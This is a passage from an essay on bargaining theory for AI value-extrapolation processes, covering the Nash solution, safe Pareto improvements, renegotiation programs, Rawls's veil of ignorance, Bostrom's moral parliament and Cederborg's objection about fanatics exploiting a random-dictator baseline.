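Nash had already found another game that leads to his solution. As Kıbrıs describes it, two players each demand a payoff, as in the division game, but if their demands are incompatible, they still have some chance of getting them. As that chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. So a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible may be enough to single out one of the many equilibria.

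These results support the hope that reason leads to one standard, but they depend on the procedure. Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's game in 1988 and found that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution survived, as described in *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003). *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's game, and then only the egalitarian solution survives, which gives both parties equal gains.

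Even the freedom to revise claims can change the outcome of bargaining. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), players can either revise their claims or press them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. They reach the Nash solution if the game allows no revisions and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it allows all revisions.

Other changes make no difference. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's procedure can produce inefficient outcomes, but reached the same conclusion with a modified version. A more serious worry is that van Damme requires every rule to treat identical parties identically, which excludes rules such as "Alice always gets nine tenths". This requirement seems to assume part of what a sceptic doubts. But the game in Trockel's *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002) allows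 every bargaining rule and any number of parties, and it also leads to Nash's solution.

The Nash solution therefore has more support than its rivals, but somebody still has to choose the procedure. A program game has no referee unless the parties' programs provide one, and a party who would do better under Chun's procedure has a reason to hold out for it. The extrapolation process could act as referee, but then its designers would be setting the standard of fairness by choosing the procedure.

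### Choosing a standard to get more

If programs can carry standards of fairness, people can choose those standards for strategic reasons. A LessWrong commenter tried to avoid this problem in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if neither does, they crash and each gets 0.

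Each program first looks for a plan that both parties' standards recommend, such as flipping a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2.5 to each of them. If there is no such plan, each program uses a fallback. Alice's gets as much as possible for her while limiting Bob to what he would have received under her standard, minus a penalty. Bob's does the same with the roles reversed.

Suppose Alice's standard is the coin flip, her penalty is 0.1, and Bob's program always goes straight. She swerves 60% of the time, so Bob averages 2.4 and she averages 0.6, which is less than the 1 she would get by always swerving. Bob would average 2.5 under the coin flip, so he has a reason to adopt it and to make that easy for her program to detect.

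The same fallback can support an unfair standard. If Alice decides she should go straight five times out of six, Bob's share under her standard is 1.5. He gets at most 1.4 by resisting, so he does better by giving in if he is sure she won't change her mind.

Bob loses only 0.1 by resisting, though. If he sticks to the coin flip, his fallback limits Alice to 2.4, less than she would have had by agreeing with him. When the penalty is small, Bob loses little by resisting an unfair standard, but Alice also risks little by trying one. A larger penalty discourages her from exaggerating and puts more pressure on him to give in.

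Alice could also keep a fair standard but change the preferences that go into it. In the tariff negotiation, Nash's rule gives the country a tariff of 1/2 instead of 1/3 if it acts as though its payoff were t instead of √t. Kıbrıs explains that people gain under this rule by seeming less averse to risk. Mutual inspection would expose the pretence, but an idealized party who is good at changing herself might really become less risk-averse.

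Even sincere people can lose a lot when their standards differ, depending on how far apart the standards are. If the EU insists on the Nash solution, the country insists on ROSE, and each gets what the other thinks it is due, their payoffs are 0.56 and 0.58, about 10% and 7% lower than if both had accepted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

In the earlier case, each tenth of the continent is worth four times as much to Alice as to Bob. Alice wants to maximize the total benefit, so she claims all the land. Bob wants to equalize their benefits, so he claims eight tenths. If each gets what the other thinks is fair, Alice gets two tenths, Bob gets nothing, and the remaining eight tenths go unused. Stuart noted that the parties can still negotiate, for example by each offering to move its idea of fairness towards the middle if the other does too, but he warned that this would also give them an opportunity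 for blackmail.

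## The case for avoiding conflict without agreeing on fairness

In the last example, Alice and Bob each had a sincere idea of what was fair, and most of the continent still went unused. Some researchers therefore set aside the question of fair shares and try to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. The parties bargain as they would have anyway, but they agree beforehand that failure will lead to a less harmful outcome than it otherwise would.

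### Replacing the war

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call this kind of agreement a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if it leaves nobody worse off no matter how the parties would have bargained, so they don't have to predict who would have won.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or give it up, and can send an army or only the country's leader. Sending an army is the better choice whatever the other side does, because a country with an army can invade one without. So both representatives send armies, and if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

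The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, with the options renamed. They should demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have demanded it with an army, but if both demand it, the resulting clash is harmless.

It matters that the representatives still treat the clash as a war. A new calculation with the division game shows why. When the parties were choosing between asking for 4 and asking for 6, each asked for 6 a third of the time, and they clashed in one case out of nine. Suppose a clash now gives each of them 3 instead of nothing. If the other party asks for 6 with probability r, the two choices are equally good when

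6(1 − r) + 3r = 4, or r = 2/3.

The parties now clash in four cases out of nine, and each still averages 4. Clashes do less harm than before, but the parties bargain harder, which cancels the whole benefit. If they had kept asking for 6 only a third of the time, each would have averaged 4.33.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does. They also assume that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units of payoff. The second assumption could fail if a name makes one option stand out, but it is much weaker than a prediction of who gets the desert.

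The countries can enforce the arrangement with a program that plays the harmless version against a copy of itself and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can make any safe Pareto improvement a program equilibrium, as long as each party would have got at least its security level without the improvement.

Safe improvements can't replace an outcome that is efficient but lopsided. Suppose bargaining would give Alice 4 and Bob 0 half the time, and the reverse otherwise. Each averages 2, so both might prefer getting 3 for sure. But switching to 3 each isn't a safe improvement, because whoever would have got 4 loses 1.

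### How sensible programs miss the meeting

Representatives with good judgement do much of the work in that example. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask what happens when each party simply submits the program that it expects to do best. In their Scheduling Game, Alice and Bob meet only if they pick the same time slot:

| | Bob picks slot 1 | Bob picks slot 2 | Bob picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
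| Alice picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Alice picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alice thinks Bob has probably submitted a flexible program, which picks slot 2 unless her program is "always pick slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1 too. This would be a sensible choice for him, since it gets him his favourite slot if she is willing to yield and avoids a clash if she isn't. Her best reply is to always pick slot 1, which gets her 3 if she is right about his program.

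She should insist on slot 1 even if she isn't sure that Bob's program is flexible. He might be committed to slot 2, but she can get at most 1 by not insisting, so insisting is better whenever she thinks the chance of a flexible program is above one third. If Bob reasons the same way about her, both insist and both get 0. Each made the best choice given their beliefs, but both beliefs were wrong.

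### A program that renegotiates

A renegotiation program starts from whatever program the party would have submitted anyway, which is called its default. It adds a rule that names replacements for bad outcomes, and each replacement has to be at least as good for both parties. Alice's program runs as follows:

1. Check whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
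3. Apply both parties' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules name the same replacement, play Alice's part in it.
5. If they name different replacements, do what Alice's default would have done against Bob's default.
6. If Bob's program isn't a renegotiation program, run Alice's default against it.

If the defaults select slots 1 and 2, and both rules replace a clash with slot 3, Alice and Bob meet in slot 3 and get 1 each.

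Alice seems to risk nothing by using this program, provided Bob doesn't treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. If Bob doesn't renegotiate, or names a different replacement, she acts as her default would have acted. If he names the same replacement, she does at least as well as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, Bob's program responds to hers exactly as it would have responded to her default. They think it implausible that anyone would punish a willingness to renegotiate that made no difference to them.

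Greed is a more likely motive than spite, since Bob might demand more from someone who has a way to make a clash less damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that Alice can withhold the replacement from anyone who bargains harder against people who renegotiate, which would remove the reason to do so. But it acknowledges that this might not work if Bob sets his demands using only crude information, such as whether Alice renegotiates at all, and ignores her conditions.

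### A guaranteed minimum

Alice and Bob still have to name the same replacement. If she wants to replace a clash with slot 1 and he wants slot 2, they are back in the original dispute.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have each party name a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. If they don't, the default outcome stands. The parties shouldn't need to bargain over the shared rule, because someone who prefers a different rule can get the same results as that rule by changing her set. They only have to agree on some rule, much as they have to agree on a programming language.

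The sets guarantee each party at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Of these, Alice likes slot 2 least and Bob likes slot 1 least, and each gets a payoff of 1 from their least favourite. The guaranteed payoffs are therefore (1, 1), the same as in slot 3.

Starting from a clash worth (0, 0), the parties reach this minimum as follows:

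1. Alice adds to her set every outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and gives her at least 1.
2. Bob adds every outcome that gives Alice exactly 1 and gives him at least 1.
3. Both have now added (1, 1), so the sets overlap.

This offer gives Bob no more than he would have got by agreeing to slot 1, so Alice can make it without giving him a reason to refuse slot 1.

The outcomes she adds must depend on Bob's program. Suppose their sets would otherwise overlap only at a lottery worth 2 to her and 0.8 to him. If both also accepted (1, 1) unconditionally, the shared rule might pick it, and she would get 1 instead of 2. So she adds only outcomes that improve on what the two programs would otherwise reach.

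DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, neither party expects to lose by extending its set like this, and that if both do it, each gets at least its minimum. One assumption is that Bob won't respond by removing outcomes Alice likes from his own set.

Lukas Finnveden found a problem with this assumption. Alice's program offers the minimum to anyone who uses the same kind of program, however hard they bargain, so Bob has little to lose by holding out for slot 2. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, says the program needs to be reworked. Making the offer only if Bob doesn't bargain harder looks like a straightforward fix, but the group hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

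Even if the repair works, the same assumptions can't guarantee anything noticeably better than the minimum. Suppose the parties renegotiate over many rounds, each of which must leave both better off. Alice expects Bob to concede each time and eventually accept something close to slot 1, so she offers him only tiny improvements. If he expects the same of her, they end up with payoffs just above (1, 1), although they could have averaged 2 each by flipping a coin between slots 1 and 2.

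### What the minimum is worth in the division game

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't discuss the division game, so this application of their result is new. One efficient split gives Alice 0 and Bob 10, and another gives Alice 10 and Bob 0, so each player's worst efficient outcome is 0. The result therefore guarantees them only (0, 0), which is no better than what they get if they fail to agree.

The guarantee would be worth something if failing to agree were worse than giving in. Suppose demands totalling more than 10 started a fight that left each party with −5. The guaranteed minimum would still be 0 each, which is 5 better than fighting. The guarantee protects people from outcomes worse than complete surrender, but it doesn't entitle them to any of the gains from an agreement.

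The extrapolation process could raise the minimum by excluding the most lopsided splits. If it excluded every split that gave either party less than 2, each party's worst efficient outcome would be 2, and the guarantee would rise to (2, 2). But choosing the number 2 would settle part of the dispute about fairness.

### Token games

Other safe improvements change what happens after every outcome, including the good ones. In a token game, each party writes a move on paper, and they reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have no direct effect, but the parties have already committed to what they will actually do for each combination of moves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) introduced the idea using commitments that can be checked afterward, as a court checks whether someone has kept a contract.

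Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply it to a version of Chicken in which Bob has a third move, "concede". If he concedes, Alice gets 8 and he gets 0, whatever she does. He would never concede without being paid, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding gives them a total of 8, and no other outcome gives them more than 6, so it becomes useful if Alice can pay him.

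| What the parties write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |

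Nobody does worse in any row. Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so the parties have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. For example, both games have an equilibrium in which each party dares one time in six, and each party's average payoff in that equilibrium is 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the token game.

The parties keep a real chance of crashing even though they could easily avoid it. If the crash became harmless while the other payoffs stayed the same, they would have more reason to dare, as in the division game when the payoff for a clash was 3.

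### Burning value, payments and bets

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that parties can sometimes benefit from being able to destroy part of their own payoffs. There may be no way to improve an outcome for Alice without also improving it for Bob, and his gain would change his incentives. If he commits to destroying the gain, Alice benefits and his incentives stay the same. But when ordinary token games between two parties can't produce an improvement, adding this ability can help only one of them.

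Payments are more powerful and can help even when neither party has a useless move like conceding. Suppose daring against someone who swerves is worth 6 to Alice but only 5 to Bob, and the one who swerves gets 1. If Alice writes "swerve" and Bob writes "dare", they would normally get 1 and 5. Instead, Alice can dare while Bob swerves, which gives them 6 and 1, and she can then pay him 4. They end up with 2 and 5, so she gains 1 and he loses nothing.

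If daring is worth 5 to both, every outcome except a crash has the same total, 6, and payments between the parties can't help. They can still sell a bet to an outsider:

1. Alice and Bob commit to actions that give them a total of 6, whatever they write.
2. They promise the outsider 24 if both write "dare", which leaves them with −9 each, just as a crash would have.
3. For every other combination, they pay each other whatever is needed to reproduce the original payoffs.
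4. They sell the promise before they play and split the price.

If a buyer expects Alice and Bob each to dare one time in six, the buyer expects a payout in one case out of 36, so the promise is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Alice and Bob then gain 1/3 each, whatever they write. This is the reverse of buying insurance, because they receive money at the start and pay when things go badly.

An improvement of this kind exists in nearly every game where some outcomes have a higher total than others. But it requires that the buyer can't influence the game, that Alice and Bob make no other commitments before the sale, and that they don't learn anything about each other from the price.

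### How often improvements exist

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-party games in which each party had between three and nine moves and all payoffs were between 0 and 1. They removed the moves that a sensible party would never make, then measured gains by treating every remaining outcome as equally likely.

| What the parties can commit to | Games with a safe improvement | Average gain in total payoff | Games in which both can gain but want different improvements |
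|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0.04 | 2.7% |
| Different preferences for their representatives | 6.4% | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 0.05 | 3.2% |
| A token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.05 | 3.2% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.15 | 8.4% |

Payments make by far the largest difference, but in 71% of the games they improve, only one party can gain. The other party loses nothing by agreeing but has no reason to agree either, and might ask for something in return.

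These figures come from random tables of numbers, unlike real disputes, so they are better evidence about which methods are powerful than about how often idealized people could use them. The figures also depend on which moves the parties would rule out. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld assumed that parties also reject a move if some random mixture of other moves is always better, the share for token games with payments rose to 51.6%.

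### Insisting on different improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the parties may not agree on which improvement to use. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia could also replace the war with an outcome in which Aliceland peacefully takes the desert. Both countries would prefer either replacement to war, but Aliceland wants the new one and Bobbesia wants the old one. If each insists on its choice, they could still end up at war.

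Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever improvement the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible after it. The accepting party still does at least as well as it would have without any improvement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much a party could lose by accepting the other's favourite improvement. In games where both parties could gain but wanted different improvements, they compared what a party gained under the other's favourite with the most it could have gained. On average, it got 9% of that maximum in token games with payments, and 46% when the parties could only give their representatives different preferences. Under the Nash solution, the figures were 62% and 82%, but both parties would have to accept that solution. A party known to accept any improvement also invites low offers, as Bob would have in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

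The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda lists this problem and two others. People who take part in a safe improvement might bargain harder because failure has become less harmful, and so might people who refuse to take part. The minimum guarantee is meant to address all three problems.

A party could discourage harder bargaining by insisting that its own participation make no difference to the other's demands. The agenda distinguishes two versions of this condition. Suppose Alice demands 60% of a pie whether or not Bob takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. She hasn't penalized him for taking part, so she meets what the Center calls participation independence. But the prospect of a safe improvement still led her to demand more, which violates what it calls foreknowledge independence. Researchers haven't settled whether the second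 condition is necessary.

Oesterheld has raised a different doubt, that a party might have an option better for it than both the safe improvement and the way the parties would have bargained by default. For example, Aliceland's new instructions are better for it than its old ones, but it might do better still by publicly ordering its army to take the desert whatever happens.

### What an extrapolation process could supply

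An extrapolation process could provide much of what these methods need. It could show each party the other's whole program, including what that program would have demanded if the party had refused to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee depends on checking that hypothetical demand, which people can rarely do in ordinary life. The AI could also run the lotteries, enforce the payments and leave part of someone's share unused.

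The process could also try to keep people from becoming greedier by asking a model of Alice for her demands, holding her to the answer, and only then telling her that safe improvements exist. But idealized parties are supposed to know how the process works, so it would have to either withhold that knowledge or accept demands from someone who already expects that failure would do little harm.

Payments would need a currency, perhaps the limited influence that each party has in Arbital's proposal. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that payments lose no value when transferred and that nobody runs out of currency, and influence might not meet either condition. For example, a person who cares about only one issue might get very little from extra influence over other issues.

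An outside bettor would be harder to find, because the process is meant to include everyone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that two groups playing separate games could swap their promises instead of selling them. Among idealized people, this would work only for groups with no stake in each other's disputes.

Changing a representative's preferences is riskier when the representative is a model of the person. The process is meant to find out what Alice wants, so if it made her model fear a harmless clash as much as a war, it would have to keep that invented fear out of its account of her wishes. It could instead give the altered preferences to a separate negotiator, but it would then have to rely on that negotiator to bargain as she would.

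The process might also choose the improvement itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study someone who picks which game other people will play. In one example, the chooser can replace a game of Chicken with another that has the same structure but gives both players more in every outcome. If the players treat the two games alike, the chooser knows the new game is better without predicting who will swerve. If an extrapolation process made this kind of choice, the parties could no longer hold out for different improvements. But when several improvements are available, the process would decide who gains most, and the framework allows a chooser to favour one player.

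Avoiding conflict without agreeing on fairness matters most if failure to agree would be a disaster. If the AI does nothing when people disagree, and the process doesn't let them harm each other, there is no destructive conflict to avoid, and they can lose only the benefit of an agreement.

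## The case that the parties should not bargain at all

An extrapolation process that shows people one another's policies must have access to all of them. Its designers could therefore skip the bargaining and have the process set the terms. In the division game, the process would work out what Alice and Bob want and announce a split, without either of them submitting a program. Neither could gain by being stubborn.

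### Deleting a thought

Yudkowsky proposes a small intervention of this kind. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily live in a world where they could own artificial people and hurt them. To guard against this, he adds a check:

1. The process extrapolates everyone.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project. They vote yes or no on the first result but can't amend it.
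3. If they vote no, the process extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again. If they still say no, the AI shuts down safely.

A modelled person who knew about the vote might adjust her wishes to get them past it. Yudkowsky therefore wants the process to delete any concern she has about being checked and continue as if she had never had it. The contributors might also be strategic and reject a tolerable result because they expect to prefer the next one. The process removes that consideration from their models too, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

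These instructions apply only to the contributors' check, not to bargaining among the parties, so someone who rejects every plan that gives her less than seven tenths would keep her policy. But designers could extend the idea by deleting Alice's belief that Bob will give in and seeing what she then asks for.

### Tactics and character

Suppose Alice insists on six tenths of the continent only because she expects Bob to yield. She loses nothing she values when the process deletes that expectation. But if she insists because she thinks the land is sacred, her demand expresses something she values, and deleting it would defeat the purpose of modelling her.

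Many reasons are partly strategic and partly a matter of character. Someone who has negotiated wages for thirty years may feel real anger at a low offer, and may have learned to feel it because angry negotiators do better. Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates only with people who will do the same. This strategy is also a large part of her character, because without it she would either cheat people who cooperate or let others take advantage of her.

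You could test whether Alice's refusal is tactical by asking what she would do if nobody could predict her decision or ever learn of it. If she would still turn down 1 out of 10, she isn't trying to influence anyone. The test isn't perfect, because some people sincerely care about being seen to stand up for themselves. An idealized person might also approve of her own tactics after full reflection, in which case the process would override a wish that survived idealization.

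Deleting thoughts also conflicts with the condition that idealized parties know everything the AI knows. A defender could reply that a juror who disregards improper evidence doesn't become a different person. That reply seems right if the deletion removes one narrow worry about a vote, but it is less convincing if the deletion removes everything a person has learned about dealing with other people.

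### An arbitrator

An arbitrator could ignore people's tactics without removing them. It would read what each person wants and apply a fixed rule, so a policy of refusing would have no effect.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) studies a similar problem in which the parties are the moral theories one person finds plausible. One of its examples also works for people. Suppose Alice wants the whole continent wild and Bob wants cities all over it. Each gets a payoff of 1 from their favourite plan, 0 from the other's, and 0.7 from a mixed plan. If disagreement is worth 0 to both, the Nash solution maximizes the product of their payoffs. It is therefore the mixed plan, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while tossing a coin between the extremes gives only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Alice can't get more by announcing that she would reject the mixed plan.

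She can't gain by lying either, because this arbitrator doesn't rely on what people report. Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that most voting systems give people a reason to misrepresent their preferences. She could still change the result here by actually changing her preferences.

The parties no longer have anything to bargain over, but people outside the process can still argue about its design, including how much weight each party gets. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt build weights into Nash's rule by raising each party's gain to the power of its weight. In this example, the mixed plan wins as long as neither party has more than 70% of the weight. If Alice has 80%, the rule selects a lottery with a one-third chance of leaving the continent wild and a two-thirds chance of using the mixed plan. The lottery is worth 0.8 to Alice and 0.47 to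 Bob.

A commenter on the Arbital page lists some weightings people might defend. The AI could give equal weight to every living person, to every creature it could plausibly extrapolate, or to every human who has ever lived. A rich person might prefer weights based on present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these stands out enough to end the argument. Yudkowsky favours counting the people alive now, because that boundary is simple and includes everyone in today's politics, and because those people could still decide to include others.

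The designers also have to choose the disagreement outcome. When the parties are moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write, there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, so the theorist has to pick something. They suggest each party's worst outcome, a lottery that lets one party decide everything, or doing nothing. In the dispute over the continent, the choice can matter more than the rule:

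| Disagreement outcome | Alice gets | Bob gets | Nash's rule then selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's worst outcome | 0 | 0 | The mixed plan |
| A coin toss decides who gets their way | 0.5 | 0.5 | The mixed plan |
| Nobody touches the continent, which is now wild | 1 | 0 | A wild continent |

In the last row, every plan that helps Bob leaves Alice with less than she already has, so the outcome is settled against Bob before arbitration begins. The commenter questions whether doing nothing is neutral by asking what a decent person should do on becoming dictator of the world tomorrow. People could justifiably object both to redistributing everything equally and to leaving everything as it is, the commenter observes.

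### Parties who don't know who they are

The philosopher John Rawls had a different way to stop people from exploiting a strong position. In his thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Original Position*, people choose the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or values.

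Rawls contrasts the parties behind his veil of ignorance with the people in John Locke's older account of the social contract, who know their own circumstances. In Locke's account, the rich and powerful can use their "threat advantage" to get better terms, and most people agree to a constitution that gives only propertied men a vote. Behind the veil, Rawls writes in *A Theory of Justice*, nobody can design principles to favour his own condition. Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, stresses that Rawls's parties still have ordinary tastes and convictions, but are temporarily ignorant of them and have to agree before their self-knowledge returns.

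Idealized parties know themselves perfectly, which makes them almost the opposite of parties who don't know who they are. A process could use both kinds, with ignorant models choosing the rule and fully informed ones supplying the wishes it applies to. The ignorant model of Alice then couldn't favour her, because it wouldn't know whether it was Alice or Bob.

But the veil doesn't settle what is fair. In the earlier case, each tenth of the continent is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Suppose you have an equal chance of being either of them.

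| Division | Alice's benefit | Bob's benefit | Your average | The worse-off person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets everything | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Five tenths each | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Two tenths for Alice, eight for Bob | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Giving everything to Alice produces the best average, but a very cautious person would choose the last row. Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, compares the right frame of mind to designing a practice in which your enemy will assign you your place, which also favors the last row. Rawls's parties don't know their own psychological quirks, so whoever designs the procedure has to decide how cautious they are. Alice and Bob's disagreement about fairness has therefore become a disagreement about attitudes to risk.

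The 1958 essay has a milder procedure. Its parties know who they are, but they must agree on principles for judging complaints before anyone can make one, and those principles bind them in future cases that nobody can foresee. Someone who proposes a principle that suits her today therefore has to worry that it will hurt her later. This works well for a society that expects many disputes, but less well for an extrapolation process that runs once, because fully informed parties could work out immediately whom each principle would favour.

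### The parliament

Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Yudkowsky adopted for larger conflicts, lets the parties bargain but controls the conditions. Bostrom designed it in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009) for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates trade support and then vote. Someone who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism, which counts everyone's happiness equally, might live selfishly but donate part of their income to preventing human extinction.

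If the majority always won, 51 of the 100 delegates could ignore the other 49. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In the dispute over the continent, the 51 delegates who want wilderness would then get an expected value of 0.51 from voting for it, and the 49 who want cities would get 0.49 from voting for them. Both groups do better with the mixed plan, which is worth 0.7 to each.

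Newberry and Ord illustrate the effect with Kira, who is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 think that eating pork is always forbidden. Only the 10 who care about all animals would strongly object to linguine with clams. But nobody would strongly object to lentil curry, and delegates who fear losing the lottery have a reason to compromise, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it.

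The option with the most votes wins and the lottery never takes place, "unbeknownst to the delegates", as Bostrom puts it. Newberry and Ord admit that a real parliament would notice this, but say we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know. The stipulation is harmless when the delegates stand for theories in Kira's head. But if they are idealized people who know everything the AI knows, the process has to hide from them how it counts their votes, which means deleting another of their thoughts.

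The pretended lottery also determines the disagreement outcome. If bargaining fails, each delegate votes for their favourite option, so each expects a small chance of deciding everything. Theorists call this a random-dictator baseline.

### People who want others to suffer

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that this baseline gives most power to the people who most want to hurt others. He imagines a small group of fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. The bargaining would go as follows:

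1. Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment, which gives it a small chance of winning the supposed lottery.
2. The heretics' delegates dread even a small chance, because a very capable AI would design the punishment.
3. The fanatics would give up that small chance in return for a lesser punishment that was nearly certain.
4. The heretics' delegates think that this is better than the lottery, so most of them vote for it.
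5. The lesser punishment gets the most votes and the AI carries it out.

The heretics have voted for their own punishment to avoid a lottery that was never going to happen. That punishment can itself be horrific, as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, a theory can't get more delegates by treating every issue as vitally important, and Newberry and Ord had argued that this makes the parliament resist fanaticism. But Cederborg's fanatics get their power from how much everyone else has to fear, so they don't need more delegates.

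Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added a note to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely prefer to create a hell for everyone else. Count a good future as 1, nothing at all as 0 and hell as −100. The random-dictator baseline is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the others. Since that is worse than nothing, they would rather hand over all the world's resources, on condition that the 1% don't hurt them, than take their chances with the lottery. Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% could "steal the entire future", and that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

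The same formula gives the baseline for other numbers:

| Share who want to harm the rest | Hell is 10 times as bad as a good future is good | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.899 | −0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.890 | −0.010 | −9.010 |

These figures are the least the others would accept, and they might get more. The others would rather hand over everything than accept a baseline of −0.01, but many other deals would be better for them still, and the parties would have to bargain over those. A deal also requires that the 1% want something besides other people's misery. If their payoffs were the exact reverse of everyone else's, no deal could benefit both sides, and only the lottery would be left.

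But people don't have to be so extreme to benefit from being cruel. Cederborg also imagines a man who wants to punish everyone else but would give this up for extra influence over distant galaxies. The crueller his original wish, the more extra influence he can get for dropping it.

### Majorities and vetoes

The simplest fix is to drop the pretence of a lottery and tell delegates that the majority wins. Fanatics with 1% of the votes then have no hope of winning and so no leverage. Cederborg replies that any united majority, even 51%, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, including harm them.

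Majority preferences can also form a cycle. In an example from Newberry and Ord, a third of the delegates prefer A to B to C, a third B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If the parliament votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

Another proposal keeps the lottery but lets the winner choose only among changes that leave nobody worse off than if no superintelligent AI existed. This rules out punishing heretics, but Cederborg objects that it may rule out everything else too. Suppose one man believes a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no AI than one that spares them. If the AI spares the heretics, he is worse off than with no AI, and if it punishes them, they are. One such man and one heretic, among billions of people,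 are enough to rule out every option.

The veto can arise without hatred. In another of Cederborg's examples, builders in ancient Egypt took the stones of one temple to build a later one, which has since also fallen down. One man believes that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple must do so, and another believes the same about the newer one. Neither would accept an AI that restored the other man's temple. Almost nobody else would mind either way, but the two men's objections leave the AI with no permitted action.

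A defender of the proposal answered with an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and an AI can make twenty more. Each cake that goes to a heretic bothers the fanatic as much as one of his own pleases him. If each heretic gets one more and the fanatic gets eleven, he gains 11 and loses 9, so everyone is better off. A deal is possible whenever each person's own gain outweighs their resentment of the others' gains.

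This works only if the fanatic will trade, and Cederborg's objector won't trade for any number of cakes. Even when it works, the fanatic gets more than half of the new cakes, because he needs more than nine to make up for his resentment.

The same defender then suggested comparing each option with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that nobody could veto a plan merely because someone had built the AI. Cederborg answered that some people wouldn't regard an inactive AI as being in charge, and would object as soon as it acted. The defender found this much less convincing than the original objection. He also thought that with so many stars within reach, there should be many ways to benefit everybody unless some people's demands were pathological. But extra stars don't resolve the contradictory demands Cederborg describes, in which one person insists on what another refuses.

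### Leaving out cruel wishes

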